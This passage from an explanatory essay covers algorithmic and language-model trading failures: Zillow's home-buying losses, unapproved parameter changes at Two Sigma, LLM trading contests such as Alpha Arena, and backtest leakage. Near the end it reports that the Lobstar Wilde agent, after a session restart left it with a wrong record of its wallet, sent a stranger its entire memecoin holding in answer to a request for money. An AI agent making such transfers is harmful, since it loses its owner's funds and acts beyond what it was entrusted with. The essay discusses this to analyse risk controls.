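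The company's stated reason was that house prices had been much harder to forecast than it expected. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said on the earnings call that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible", as Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reported. The errors had been in both directions. In the call's transcript, Zillow (2021) gave plus 5.76% for the second quarter and an expected minus 5% to minus 7% for the fourth. In its letter, the company blamed the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market, and then a rise in prices at an unprecedented rate.

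Buying more houses does not reduce the error from misjudging the whole market, just as holding many trades did not protect LTCM when they all lost money together. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). If it misjudged each one by 5% for unrelated reasons, such as a bad roof or a noisy road, the average would typically be off by only about 0.05%, but a 5% error about the whole housing market would leave the average off by the full 5%.

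### How a model that is right on average can overpay every time

Even the unrelated errors may not cancel, because owners choose which offers to accept, much as fast traders choose which old quotes to use.

Suppose that every house is worth $400,000 and the model's estimate is equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low. The buyer offers the model's estimate, so half the owners receive an offer of $420,000 and the other half $380,000. If the owners know what their houses are worth, they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The estimates average $400,000, but the buyer overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys because of what economists call *adverse selection*.

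Testing the model on past sales would not reveal the problem, because the test would compare estimates with prices for all houses, and the average error would be zero. The buyer has to measure the error on accepted offers alone, which it can't do until it resells those houses months later.

Real owners are not all so well informed, and some will take a lower price to sell quickly. Suppose that 40 out of 100 owners accept any offer no more than 5% below the true value, while the other 60 insist on at least the true value. The buyer gets 20 houses at the low price and 50 at the high one. It now overpays by about 2.1% on average, which it might recover by charging the seller a fee.

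Now suppose a manager wants to buy more houses and raises every offer by 6% of the true value. The offers are then 1% or 11% too high, and all 100 owners accept.

| | Offers from the model | Offers raised by 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought, out of 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Average overpayment | 2.1% | 6% |
| Total overpayment | $0.6 million | $2.4 million |

The number of purchases rises by 43%, which may look like success for a few months, while the total overpayment quadruples.

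### Did managers overrule the model?

Shareholders who sued Zillow allege in the *Zillow Amended Complaint* that managers decided in 2021 that the pricing model was undervaluing houses and causing the company to miss its volume targets. They allege that managers then overrode the model while telling investors that they had improved it.

According to the allegations summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), Zillow was falling behind its rivals and wanted to buy 5,000 houses a month. It had based its offers on an algorithm and the judgment of pricing analysts, but a programme called Project Ketchup allegedly raised those offers with "overlays". Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, an unofficial summary of the case, puts the alleged increase at 4% to 8%. It adds that Zillow allegedly cut what it paid contractors, some of whom then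 refused the work, so unrenovated houses piled up.

The alleged overlays are about the right size to explain the loss. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021) lists its unsold inventory at $3.76 billion after the write-down, so the $304 million write-down was about 7.5% of the inventory's earlier value. However, an unexpected slowdown in house prices could also have produced a loss of that size.

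Evidence also supports Zillow's explanation. The second-quarter result was far outside the company's two-point range, and Zillow had bought many of those houses before the alleged overlays could have had much effect. The forecasts were therefore poor even when Zillow happened to profit from them.

The two accounts fit together fairly well. In a market rising faster than the model expected, Zillow's offers would have been too low, so it would have earned a lot on each house but bought too few. A manager who saw those results could reasonably conclude that the model was too cautious. Raising every offer by several percent would then have corrected the spring's error just as the market was changing, and the new offers would have been too high.

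No trial has tested these allegations. The court refused to dismiss most of the case in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), and in October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle it (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needed the court's approval. Three weeks before the agreement, the US Supreme Court had declined to hear Zillow's objection to the shareholders suing as a group, so the company had a good reason to settle whether or not the allegations were true.

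The write-down was based on a forecast that seems to have been too pessimistic. Zillow (2022) told shareholders the following February that it was selling the remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had expected. Unlike LTCM, Zillow could sell in an orderly way, because it had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it decided to stop.

A limit on unsold houses would have reduced the loss whichever account is right. Zillow sold 3,032 houses in the third quarter of 2021, less than a third of the number it bought. Its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to more than seven times that amount nine months later. The company had spent billions of dollars on houses based on its forecasts before it had resold enough of them to test those forecasts.

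## 2021 to 2025: unapproved parameter changes at Two Sigma

Between November 2021 and August 2023, a researcher at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm, changed parameters without approval in fourteen models that were already trading. As a result, some funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others about $165 million less.

These figures come from the SEC's order against the firm of 16 January 2025. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings.

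### A locked file and an open database

Two Sigma kept the code for its live models in a secure file called the Jar, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Only the firm's engineers could update the Jar, so researchers could not change the code on their own.

Over time, the models needed more parameters. A simple rule for picking cheap shares may have a dozen, but a machine-learning model can have millions, which a program finds by searching past data. Researchers began to store larger sets of parameters in a database called celFS and connected them to the code in the Jar. Researchers and various other staff could edit the database.

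The Jar still protected the formulas, but anyone who could edit celFS could change their results. For example, if a formula multiplies a forecast by a number stored in celFS, changing that number from 1 to 2 doubles the forecast without changing the code.

### Four years of warnings

Employees had recognised the problem by March 2019 and told senior management. Several people, including one of the firm's two founders, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on one. The subject came up again several times. In January 2022, a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that the firm was working to limit access. By then, the researcher had been changing parameters for about two months.

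An employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models, but staff restored them before the market opened, so the accident did no harm. In June 2022, Two Sigma responded by letting only certain engineers edit the parameters. Anyone else had to submit a written request, known as a ticket.

The engineers controlled who entered new numbers, which stopped accidental changes by researchers. But nobody checked whether the numbers were right, so this did little to stop deliberate changes. The SEC found that the researcher submitted tickets for some of his changes because he knew that nobody would seriously review them.

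If Two Sigma had compared every live parameter with its approved value in June 2022, it would probably have found the ones he had already altered. It did not start monitoring celFS until August 2023. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its test-data accident in 2011.

An existing dispute between the two founders over how to run the firm may help to explain the delay. John Overdeck led the researchers and David Siegel led the engineers, according to the Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire's Two Bitter Wars*. Restricting access to celFS meant giving engineers more control over the researchers' work. In March 2023, Two Sigma reported in a regulatory filing that the dispute was affecting important research and engineering projects, but the filing did not mention celFS.

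### What a decorrelation parameter does

The researcher changed *decorrelation parameters*, which correct for overlap between models. Two models that use similar data often favour the same share for the same reason, so if the firm counts both forecasts in full, it bets twice on the same evidence.

Two Sigma's formulas are secret, so these numbers are only an illustration. Two models each forecast a return of 1 for a share. Because the models overlap, the firm subtracts 0.8 from the second forecast, which makes the combined forecast 1.2. If somebody sets the reduction to zero, the combined forecast rises to 2, and a fund that sizes its positions in proportion to the forecast buys two-thirds more of the share.

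The right reduction depends on how similar the models are. If they are equally accurate and their forecasts have a correlation of *c*, the best combined forecast when both predict 1 is

combined forecast = 2 / (1 + *c*)

| Correlation between the models | Best combined forecast | Excess position if the reduction is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2/3 | 1.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

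A reduction of 0.8 therefore suits two models with a correlation of two-thirds. The error grows with the number of models. For five models with this correlation between every pair, the best combined forecast is about 1.4, but simply adding the forecasts gives 5. In practice, an optimizer and limits on position size would prevent most of the extra buying.

Removing the reduction also makes the second model look more important. In the illustration, its share of the total rises from a sixth (0.2 of 1.2) to half. If a firm pays researchers according to how much their models contribute, the second model's author has a reason to want the reduction removed.

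The SEC identified the researcher as Jian Wu, a senior vice president, when it sued him in September 2025. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he told Two Sigma his models were producing unique forecasts, although his changes had made them effectively copy other models. It says that, as a result, the firm's clients traded in different amounts and at different times than the firm intended. Stempel's *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud* (2025) reports that US authorities say the scheme brought Wu a payment of $23.5 million. By his own account, he had earned $2.8 million the year before.

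### Why some funds gained

In October 2023, before the SEC published its figures, Two Sigma's clients had heard similar ones. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) reported $450 million of gains and $170 million of losses. The losses were measured against what the funds would have earned without the changes, so a fund could have made money and still been counted as having a loss.

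One wrong parameter can produce both results, as the coding error at AXA Rosenberg did. Suppose a fund should buy $12 million of a share but buys $20 million because the reduction is missing. If the share rises by 10%, the fund earns $2 million instead of $1.2 million. If another fund makes the same mistake with a share that falls by 10%, it loses $2 million instead of $1.2 million.

Levine (2023), in *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator*, joked that a researcher who makes clients an extra $280 million might reasonably expect a bigger bonus. He presumed that the higher returns had come with higher risk, which is a sensible guess. If a firm's forecasts are any good, larger positions will usually earn more, and Two Sigma could have taken larger positions at any time by borrowing more. The extra profit is therefore weak evidence that the new parameters were better. Showing that they were would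 require comparing the profit with the extra risk over a period longer than 21 months.

Adding up the gains and losses also hides who gained and who lost. Zuckerman and Chung reported that the funds that gained included some in which the firm's executives and employees invested, while clients bore most of the losses. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because the funds held different investments. But a client whose fund fell short got no benefit from another fund's gain until Two Sigma repaid the $165 million.

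The firm also paid $90 million in penalties, split equally between its two advisory companies. In the same case, the SEC (2025) also found that Two Sigma had broken whistleblower protection rules by requiring departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency. Employees who knew about the open database were among those best placed to warn the SEC, and this requirement gave them a reason to keep quiet if they left.

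### Correlations exposed the changes

The problem would have taken a long time to detect from the firm's returns. Two Sigma managed about $60 billion. If its funds together had a volatility of only 5% a year, they would typically gain or lose $3 billion in a year. Over nearly two years, the altered parameters caused gains and losses that added up to about $620 million and partly cancelled out. People also rarely investigate a fund for doing better than expected.

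Executives instead noticed in the summer of 2023 that some of the models were more closely correlated than they should have been, according to Zuckerman and Chung. Checking the correlation between models is a much quicker test, because each model makes a forecast for every share it covers. With 1,000 independent forecasts, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03. In the illustration, the second model's contribution has no correlation with the first while the reduction is in place, and a correlation of 0.67 once the reduction is removed. One day of forecasts would show the difference, even if similarities between companies meant that the 1,000 forecasts held only as much information as 100 independent ones.

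The test works only if someone runs it on the live models and has a record of what the correlation should be. Someone other than the researcher who built the model should also keep that record. Prosecutors allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would behave after approval. If so, the firm's records of the approved models were misleading.

### Is a new setting a new model?

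A person close to the matter told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had adjusted how the models were calibrated but had not altered the models themselves. Many firms treat recalibration as more routine than a change of code. But in the illustration, a client would own the same shares whether the reduction was set to zero or deleted from the formula. Aaron Brown, an experienced quantitative investor with no knowledge of the case, told the reporters that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

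The unapproved changes were deployment faults that caused miscalibration by giving some evidence too much weight in the combined forecasts. New market data or a better estimate would not have helped, because the firm already had approved values and was not using them.

A firm can protect parameters much as it protects code. When it approves a model, it stores a copy of the parameters and a *hash*, a short string calculated from the parameters that changes if any of them is edited. Each morning, the trading system recalculates the hash from the live parameters and does not trade if it differs from the stored one. This would have caught direct edits to celFS at the next opening. It would not have caught changes made through tickets if the engineers had also updated the approved copy, so somebody still has to judge each request.

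Machine-learning models make this harder, because firms regularly retrain them on new data, which may change every parameter. A reviewer can't usefully read a million new numbers, but can run the old and new versions on the same day's data and compare the trades. If positions change by 1%, the new version can probably go live, but if they grow by two-thirds, somebody should ask why.

The system should compare each version with the last one that a person approved. If it compares each version only with the previous day's, a researcher can make a large change in small steps. Increases of 1% a day would make a position about two-thirds larger in 52 trading days.

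Reviews take time, and a firm sometimes has to repair a model within minutes, as Two Sigma had to when it restored the overwritten parameters in 2022. A firm could allow such repairs by letting engineers return to the last approved version without asking, while requiring a review for anything new.

### The charges against the researcher

On 11 September 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment charging Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Its announcement, *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, described him as a fugitive. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC is also suing to make him return his gains, pay a penalty and leave the investment industry.

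In December 2023, Wu had petitioned a New York court for the names of employees who had spoken about him to investors and journalists, saying he planned to sue them for defamation. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that in the petition he denied responsibility for any losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls". He said researchers commonly made unapproved changes to models they had designed. The court closed the case in March 2024, the year Two Sigma fired him.

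The SEC's findings against Two Sigma support part of this defence. The firm had no adequate written policy on parameter changes, many people could make them, and managers had known about the problem for years. If other researchers were doing the same, Wu could reasonably have thought that changing a parameter was allowed.

Weak controls do not explain the most serious allegations, which concern deception and remain unproven. Prosecutors say that Wu misled the firm about how his models would perform. According to Stempel, the authorities also say that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after Two Sigma began investigating. A researcher who believed his changes were routine would have had little reason to hide them.

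Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of performance grants it had awarded Wu for 2021 and 2022. When the SEC sued, the firm had not recovered the $17.8 million it had paid him in cash bonuses for those two years.

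## 2023 to 2026: language models as traders

Rewording an instruction can change the trades made by a system built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word), just as a researcher at Two Sigma could change a fund's trades by editing one number. Since about 2023, researchers have let such models choose trades in simulations of past markets, and many have reported very large profits. In late 2025, a start-up gave several leading models real money to trade, and most of them lost money.

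### From a prompt to an order

Nof1, an American start-up, runs a trading contest called Alpha Arena. Its *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the contest's system worked in October 2025. Every two to three minutes, a program collected recent prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them. It put these, the account's cash and open positions, and some fixed instructions into a *prompt*, the text that a model receives. The model replied with an order in a set format, and ordinary software sent it to an exchange.

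Each order specified a coin, a direction, an amount and a level of leverage. It also included prices at which to take the profit or cut the loss, a condition that would cancel the plan, a short justification and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The models received no news and had no record of their past decisions, apart from the open positions and their exit plans.

Nof1 published one trade in full. On the morning of 19 October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259. It bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. Together with an earlier bet on another coin, this brought its leverage to 7.7. The model set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop-loss at $106,361, and gave its confidence as 0.72. Over the next 16 hours the program prompted the model for a new decision 443 times, and the model kept the position until the price reached the target. The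 trade made about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account, from a rise of less than 3% in bitcoin.

### Where old information gets in

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. Putting today's share price in the prompt updates the price but not the other figures the model learned, such as earnings. Suppose a company's shares cost $100 and it now earns $10 a share, but the model uses last year's figure of $5. It will calculate a price of 20 times earnings instead of 10, and may reject a cheap share as expensive.

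A web search can supply newer facts, but it also returns old pages. A model that relies on the date at the top of a page could repeat the United Airlines mistake of 2008.

Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and stated that order, but several models still read them from oldest to newest. In the published example, bitcoin rose from $107,726.50 to $107,982.50 over ten readings taken three minutes apart. A model reading that list backwards would treat a 27-minute-old price as current and the rise as a fall. The data was current, so checking its timestamps would not have revealed the error. Nof1 fixed the problem by listing prices from oldest to newest.

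A model that keeps no memory depends on the prompt for data about its own holdings and plans. Some models misread their plans even when the prompt included them. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote an exit plan and was later unsure how to apply one of its phrases. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 bought at 4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, but wrote down a target price of 4,477.47, a gain of only 0.3%. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and did not sell.

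### Confidence and the size of a bet

Nof1's instructions tied the size of a position to the model's stated confidence, so a miscalibrated confidence score could make a position too large or too small. Qwen3-Max usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 saw no connection between these scores and the models' results.

The Kelly criterion shows how much a wrong score could matter. For a bet with two outcomes, it gives the share of capital to risk as

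share at risk = *p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

where *p* is the probability of winning and *b* is the possible gain divided by the possible loss. In the bitcoin trade, the model stood to gain $2,974 a coin or lose $1,665, so *b* was 1.79.

| Probability of reaching the target first | Share of capital to risk |
|---|---|
| 72%, if the confidence score was a correct probability | 56% |
| 42% | 10% |
| 36%, if bitcoin moves at random with no trend | 0% |

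The model risked about 10% of its account, which was the right amount if the trade's true chance of winning was 42%, but at 36% it should not have made the trade. A confidence score would have to be very accurate to tell these two cases apart. Nof1 describes the score only as a number from 0 to 1, and without a clearer definition nobody can test whether it is right.

In the summer of 2026, 56 other agents (programs in which a model acts on its own) bet on World Cup football matches and stated probabilities for the outcomes. They bet through Polymarket, a market for bets on future events. Stair AI (2026), which organised the test, reports that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets by those probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agent bet against the outcome its reasoning favoured.

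These results suggest that the agents lost money by betting badly on reasonable forecasts. However, they come from a press release by a company that sells software for recording agents' reasoning. They also do not establish that the forecasts were accurate, because an agent that bets far too much would do better under almost any rule that made it bet less.

### Alpha Arena's first round

In a 17-day contest that ended on 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade *perpetual futures* (futures with no expiry date) on six cryptocurrencies. All the models received the same instructions and market data.

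Published accounts give the same final results for the two models that made money, but different results for the four that lost. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog gives the balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the contests, gives different losses.

| Model | Return from the founder's figures | Return reported by Sina |
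|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

The standings had been very different after nine days. According to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*, DeepSeek was up 120% and Qwen 80%, while GPT-5 and Gemini had each lost about 60%. Over the remaining eight days, DeepSeek lost 52% of its balance and Qwen lost 32%. Gemini gained at least 6%, and GPT-5's balance changed by less than 10%. An investor who chose DeepSeek or Qwen on day nine because of its gains would have done better over those eight days with Gemini or GPT-5.

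Frequent trading was one cause of the losses. Nof1 reports that trading costs largely determined the results in its trial runs, because the models kept taking profits smaller than the fees. Nof1 changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. Even so, Sina counted 238 trades by Gemini during the contest, compared with 43 by Qwen.

Suppose an exchange charges 0.05% of a position's value to open it and the same to close it. A trader whose positions are five times its capital pays 0.5% of that capital on each round trip. It loses about 19% of its money to fees after 43 round trips, and about 70% after 238. Gemini probably paid less than 70% because it took smaller positions than Qwen, but a model that trades so often needs very good forecasts to break even.

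All six models are now out of date. By Nof1's next round, less than three weeks later, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 had replaced two of them. By 2026, researchers were testing DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Claude Opus 4.7.

### How little 17 days can prove

The *Sharpe ratio* is a strategy's average yearly return above the interest rate, divided by its yearly volatility. To judge whether a good average was more than luck, researchers use a *t-statistic*, which for a trading strategy is roughly

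*t* = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

The usual minimum for a *t*-statistic is 2. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good for a fund, needs four years to reach it. Over the contest's 17 days (0.047 of a year), the same strategy would have a *t* of only about 0.2. A strategy would need a Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach 2 in that time.

The winner of a short contest may also look skilled through luck alone. If six traders have no skill and their results are unrelated, the best of them will have a *t* of about 1.3 on average. Over 17 days, that corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of about 6, which would look exceptional. A skilled trader can also easily lose to an unskilled one in that time. With equal volatility, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 56% chance of being ahead of one with no skill after 17 days, and about a 92% chance after four years.

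The contest is good evidence that several models took far too much risk, since a trader can lose more than half its capital in 17 days only if its positions are very large or very volatile. It does not prove that GPT-5 forecasts worse than Qwen, because luck could also explain the losses.

Chance within the models also affects their returns, because the software chooses each word of an answer partly at random. A number called the *seed* determines those choices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models repeatedly through the same past markets. The returns of two runs that differed only in the seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If the returns follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 4.6 points, and it would take 21 runs to measure a model's average return with a standard error of one point. Alpha Arena ran each model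 only once, over 17 days that cannot be repeated.

Nof1 warned during the contest that early success might be luck, and said that rankings had varied between trial runs. It considers the models' habits, such as Claude's reluctance to take short positions, more reliable than their returns. *LiveMACE* (2026), a newer benchmark, notes in its reference list that those findings have not been peer reviewed.

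### Later contests with real money

Nof1's next round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked American technology shares. Each model had four accounts of $10,000. One had no special rules, one required strict stop-losses, one showed the model how its rivals were doing, and one allowed high leverage.

The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, or more than $100,000, and only 6 made a profit, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the clear winner. It earned 12% overall and made money in all four of its accounts, according to ForkLog. The other seven models therefore had only two profitable accounts out of 28.

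The four profitable accounts are less impressive than they seem, because all four traded the same few shares over the same two weeks. Qwen's results are another reason for caution, because it won the first round with 43 trades but made 1,418 trades in just one of its second-round accounts, while Grok made 158 under the same rules. Nof1 had changed both the market and the instructions between rounds, so it is impossible to say which change led Qwen to trade more.

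A much larger test took place in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which users put up real cryptocurrency and a Qwen model traded it for 21 days. The software called the model 7.5 million times, about once every 14 minutes for each account. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. This test is better evidence than a contest between six accounts, but all the agents used the same model and traded *memecoins*, tokens based on internet jokes, whose prices are especially erratic. In a second test, from June to August, agents traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated money. They lost money and did worse than the ordinary traders the study compared them with.

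Business Standard also reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed 11 public trading contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. With several models in each contest, luck alone would usually produce at least one that made money.

Public contests may understate how well trading agents can perform. Moran expects that the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with private research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading agent with a lasting advantage, but says anyone who had one would keep quiet about it. He is probably right, since publicity would attract competitors, but this is not evidence that such an agent exists.

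Azhang says that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need a lot of supporting software. His company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it plans to sell tools for building trading agents, but his contests do support the claim that LLMs can't make money by themselves. Nof1 has planned another round in which models can search the web and reason for longer. The round had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

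### Backtests in which the model has read the answers

Long before these contests, researchers had tested language models with *backtests*, which simulate a strategy on past data. A backtest is misleading if it uses information that nobody had at the simulated date, a problem called *look-ahead leakage*. With an ordinary program, a careful researcher can prevent this by supplying only the data available at each date.

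The training text of a language model with an October 2023 cutoff includes articles explaining which shares rose in 2021 and why. In a backtest of 2021, the model can use this information, which a real trader would have lacked, even if the prompt contains nothing from after the simulated trading date. When the model is used to trade after its cutoff, it has the opposite problem, because its information is out of date.

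In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial data. According to the summary of their work in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced figures from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Telling the model to ignore later information did not solve the problem, and neither did hiding identifying details.

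*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models on 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023. Answers about share prices earned full marks if they were within 1% of the actual price and half marks if they were within 3%. The models scored an average of 85% on prices and 93% on how shares had reacted to events.

To measure what this knowledge might be worth, they then ran five published trading agents, all on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared their results over two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount.

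| | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Position relative to the model's cutoff of October 2023 | Before | After |
| Market return | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Agents' total returns | Starting point | 50% to 72% lower |
| Agents' Sharpe ratios | Starting point | 51% to 62% lower |

Li, Zeng and colleagues write that the returns fell to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff, but a fall of 50% to 72% leaves a positive return. The comparison covers only one period before the cutoff and one after, and different shares led the market in each. The comparison is good evidence that backtests exaggerate these agents' returns, but it does not show that memory accounts for the whole fall.

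In another test, they altered the information given to the agents, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing past prices with random ones, and found that 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. The agents may have been recalling what had really happened, or they may have been recommending famous companies whatever the data. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations because all the dates were before the cutoff.

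The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave two smaller models extra training on financial data from 2020 to 2022. The training taught the models what had happened in that period, and their accuracy on the first half of 2022 rose from a little over 50% to 72% and 77%. It also made them worse at forecasting, and their accuracy on new data fell by about a fifth.

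### Longer tests with more shares

Even without leakage, a backtest can overstate a model's performance. Many early studies used a few famous shares over a few months. One tested an agent called TradingAgents on three shares for three months, and another tested FinMem on five shares for six months. Researchers who choose Tesla and Amazon today already know that those companies succeeded, so their choice can inflate the results.

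Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, first tried to repeat some of the published results. The FinMem paper had reported a 62% return on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In the new test, FinMem earned 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%.

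The advantage mostly disappeared in a broader test that covered two decades and included companies that had since left the market. The table gives average yearly figures for randomly chosen shares.

| Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

The agents were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell. In one group of shares, chosen because their prices had been rising, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was lower.

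The study controlled which data the agents received, but it could not remove what their models had already learned about those years. Any such knowledge should have helped the agents, which makes their poor results more convincing. The models can recall past prices well but still did not do better, possibly because their training data contains much more about Tesla than about a randomly chosen company. Their recall would then help most with the shares that early studies tended to use.

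### Newer tests and favourable results

To avoid leakage, researchers can test a model on events after its training cutoff or hide the companies' identities. *FIDES-Live* (2026) cites two benchmarks from 2025, StockBench and LiveTradeBench. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) started a live contest with simulated money in November 2025 and found that models good at explaining finance often missed important events when they had to trade.

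Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University removed identifying details from Chinese shares and ran ten models through a market simulation ending in April 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 85%, compared with 37% for the main index, and five of the models beat the index.

A high return can come from taking more risk in a rising market. To separate this from skill, analysts split a portfolio's return into parts:

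return = *alpha* + *beta* × market return + luck

*Beta* measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and *alpha* is the return that market exposure does not explain. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 gains 30% when the market rises by 20%, even if the trader has no skill at choosing shares, and loses 30% when the market falls by 20%. The Tsinghua researchers also adjusted for other common patterns, such as a preference for small or cheap companies. After these adjustments, Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha of 0.2%, and the other nine models had negative alphas.

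Wang reached a similar conclusion about American shares in a test covering a rising market, a long decline and a crash. The agents saw each headline only after the minute it was actually published, and Wang ran each period with and without the companies' names. The agents bought shares with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. Investors had probably already reacted to the news by the time the agents traded.

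The agents were much better at following instructions. In all six of Wang's paired tests, adding one rule about holding cash reduced the share of money an agent kept in stocks, by an average of about 30 percentage points. Wang therefore recommends that people supply the strategy and let the model carry it out.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results in a live market. A simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The system combined language models with a conventional rule that favours shares whose prices have been rising. But the account ran with fixed fallback rules, and Jia and colleagues assessed the versions that used language models by replaying the period afterwards. Holding a constant amount of cash also worked about as well as adjusting it according to the models'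 output. The conventional parts of the system may therefore explain most of the gain. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did, and less than six months is too short to rule out luck.

### An agent that lost track of its wallet

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens with a quoted value of hundreds of thousands of dollars, for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had created the agent as a personal experiment, given it about $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to make $1 million.

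Strangers then created a memecoin named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply, according to ForkLog. Soon afterwards, a user on X asked it for 4 SOL, worth a few hundred dollars, claiming that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent sent him all the memecoins it held, more than 52 million tokens.

HODL FM reported that Pash posted an account of the accident on 23 February. According to ChainCatcher, he explained that an error in one of the agent's tools forced its session to restart, and that the agent recovered its personality from its logs but not the correct state of its wallet. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) adds that the agent mistook its whole balance for tokens it had just bought, though the blockchain held the correct balance throughout.

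ChainCatcher also reports another explanation, that the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three places. This is less convincing on its own, because the mistaken amount would have matched the agent's entire balance by coincidence, while lost information about the wallet explains why the agent sent everything.

The size of the loss depends on how one measures it. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, and The Bitcoin Street Journal at $441,000. According to Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, the recipient sold them almost immediately but received only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens. Their price rose by more than 30% as the story spread, which led some people to suspect a publicity stunt. Edge & Node says that Pash, in his account of the event, ruled out a deliberate attempt to trick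 the agent with hidden instructions, but no independent investigation has confirmed that account.

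## Which risk controls carry over to language-model traders

A few lines of code could have stopped Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens. Before each transfer, the code would compare the balance the agent reported with the balance on the blockchain, and block the transfer if they differed. This check works equally well whether a person, a formula or a language model places the order, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it.

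Most of the controls that would have prevented or reduced the losses since 1987 have this advantage. The table gives the cause of each main case, the first control that would have caught it, and whether that control would work unchanged for a language-model trader.

| Case | Cause | First control that would have caught it | Works unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurance, 1987 | Formula assumed there would always be buyers | Limit on shares held, so that the fund need not sell in a crash | Yes |
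| LTCM, 1998 | Risk estimates from calm years | Leverage limit that ignores the risk model | Yes |
| Quantitative equity funds, 2007 | Similar funds with high leverage sold together | Lower leverage limit, set in advance | Yes |
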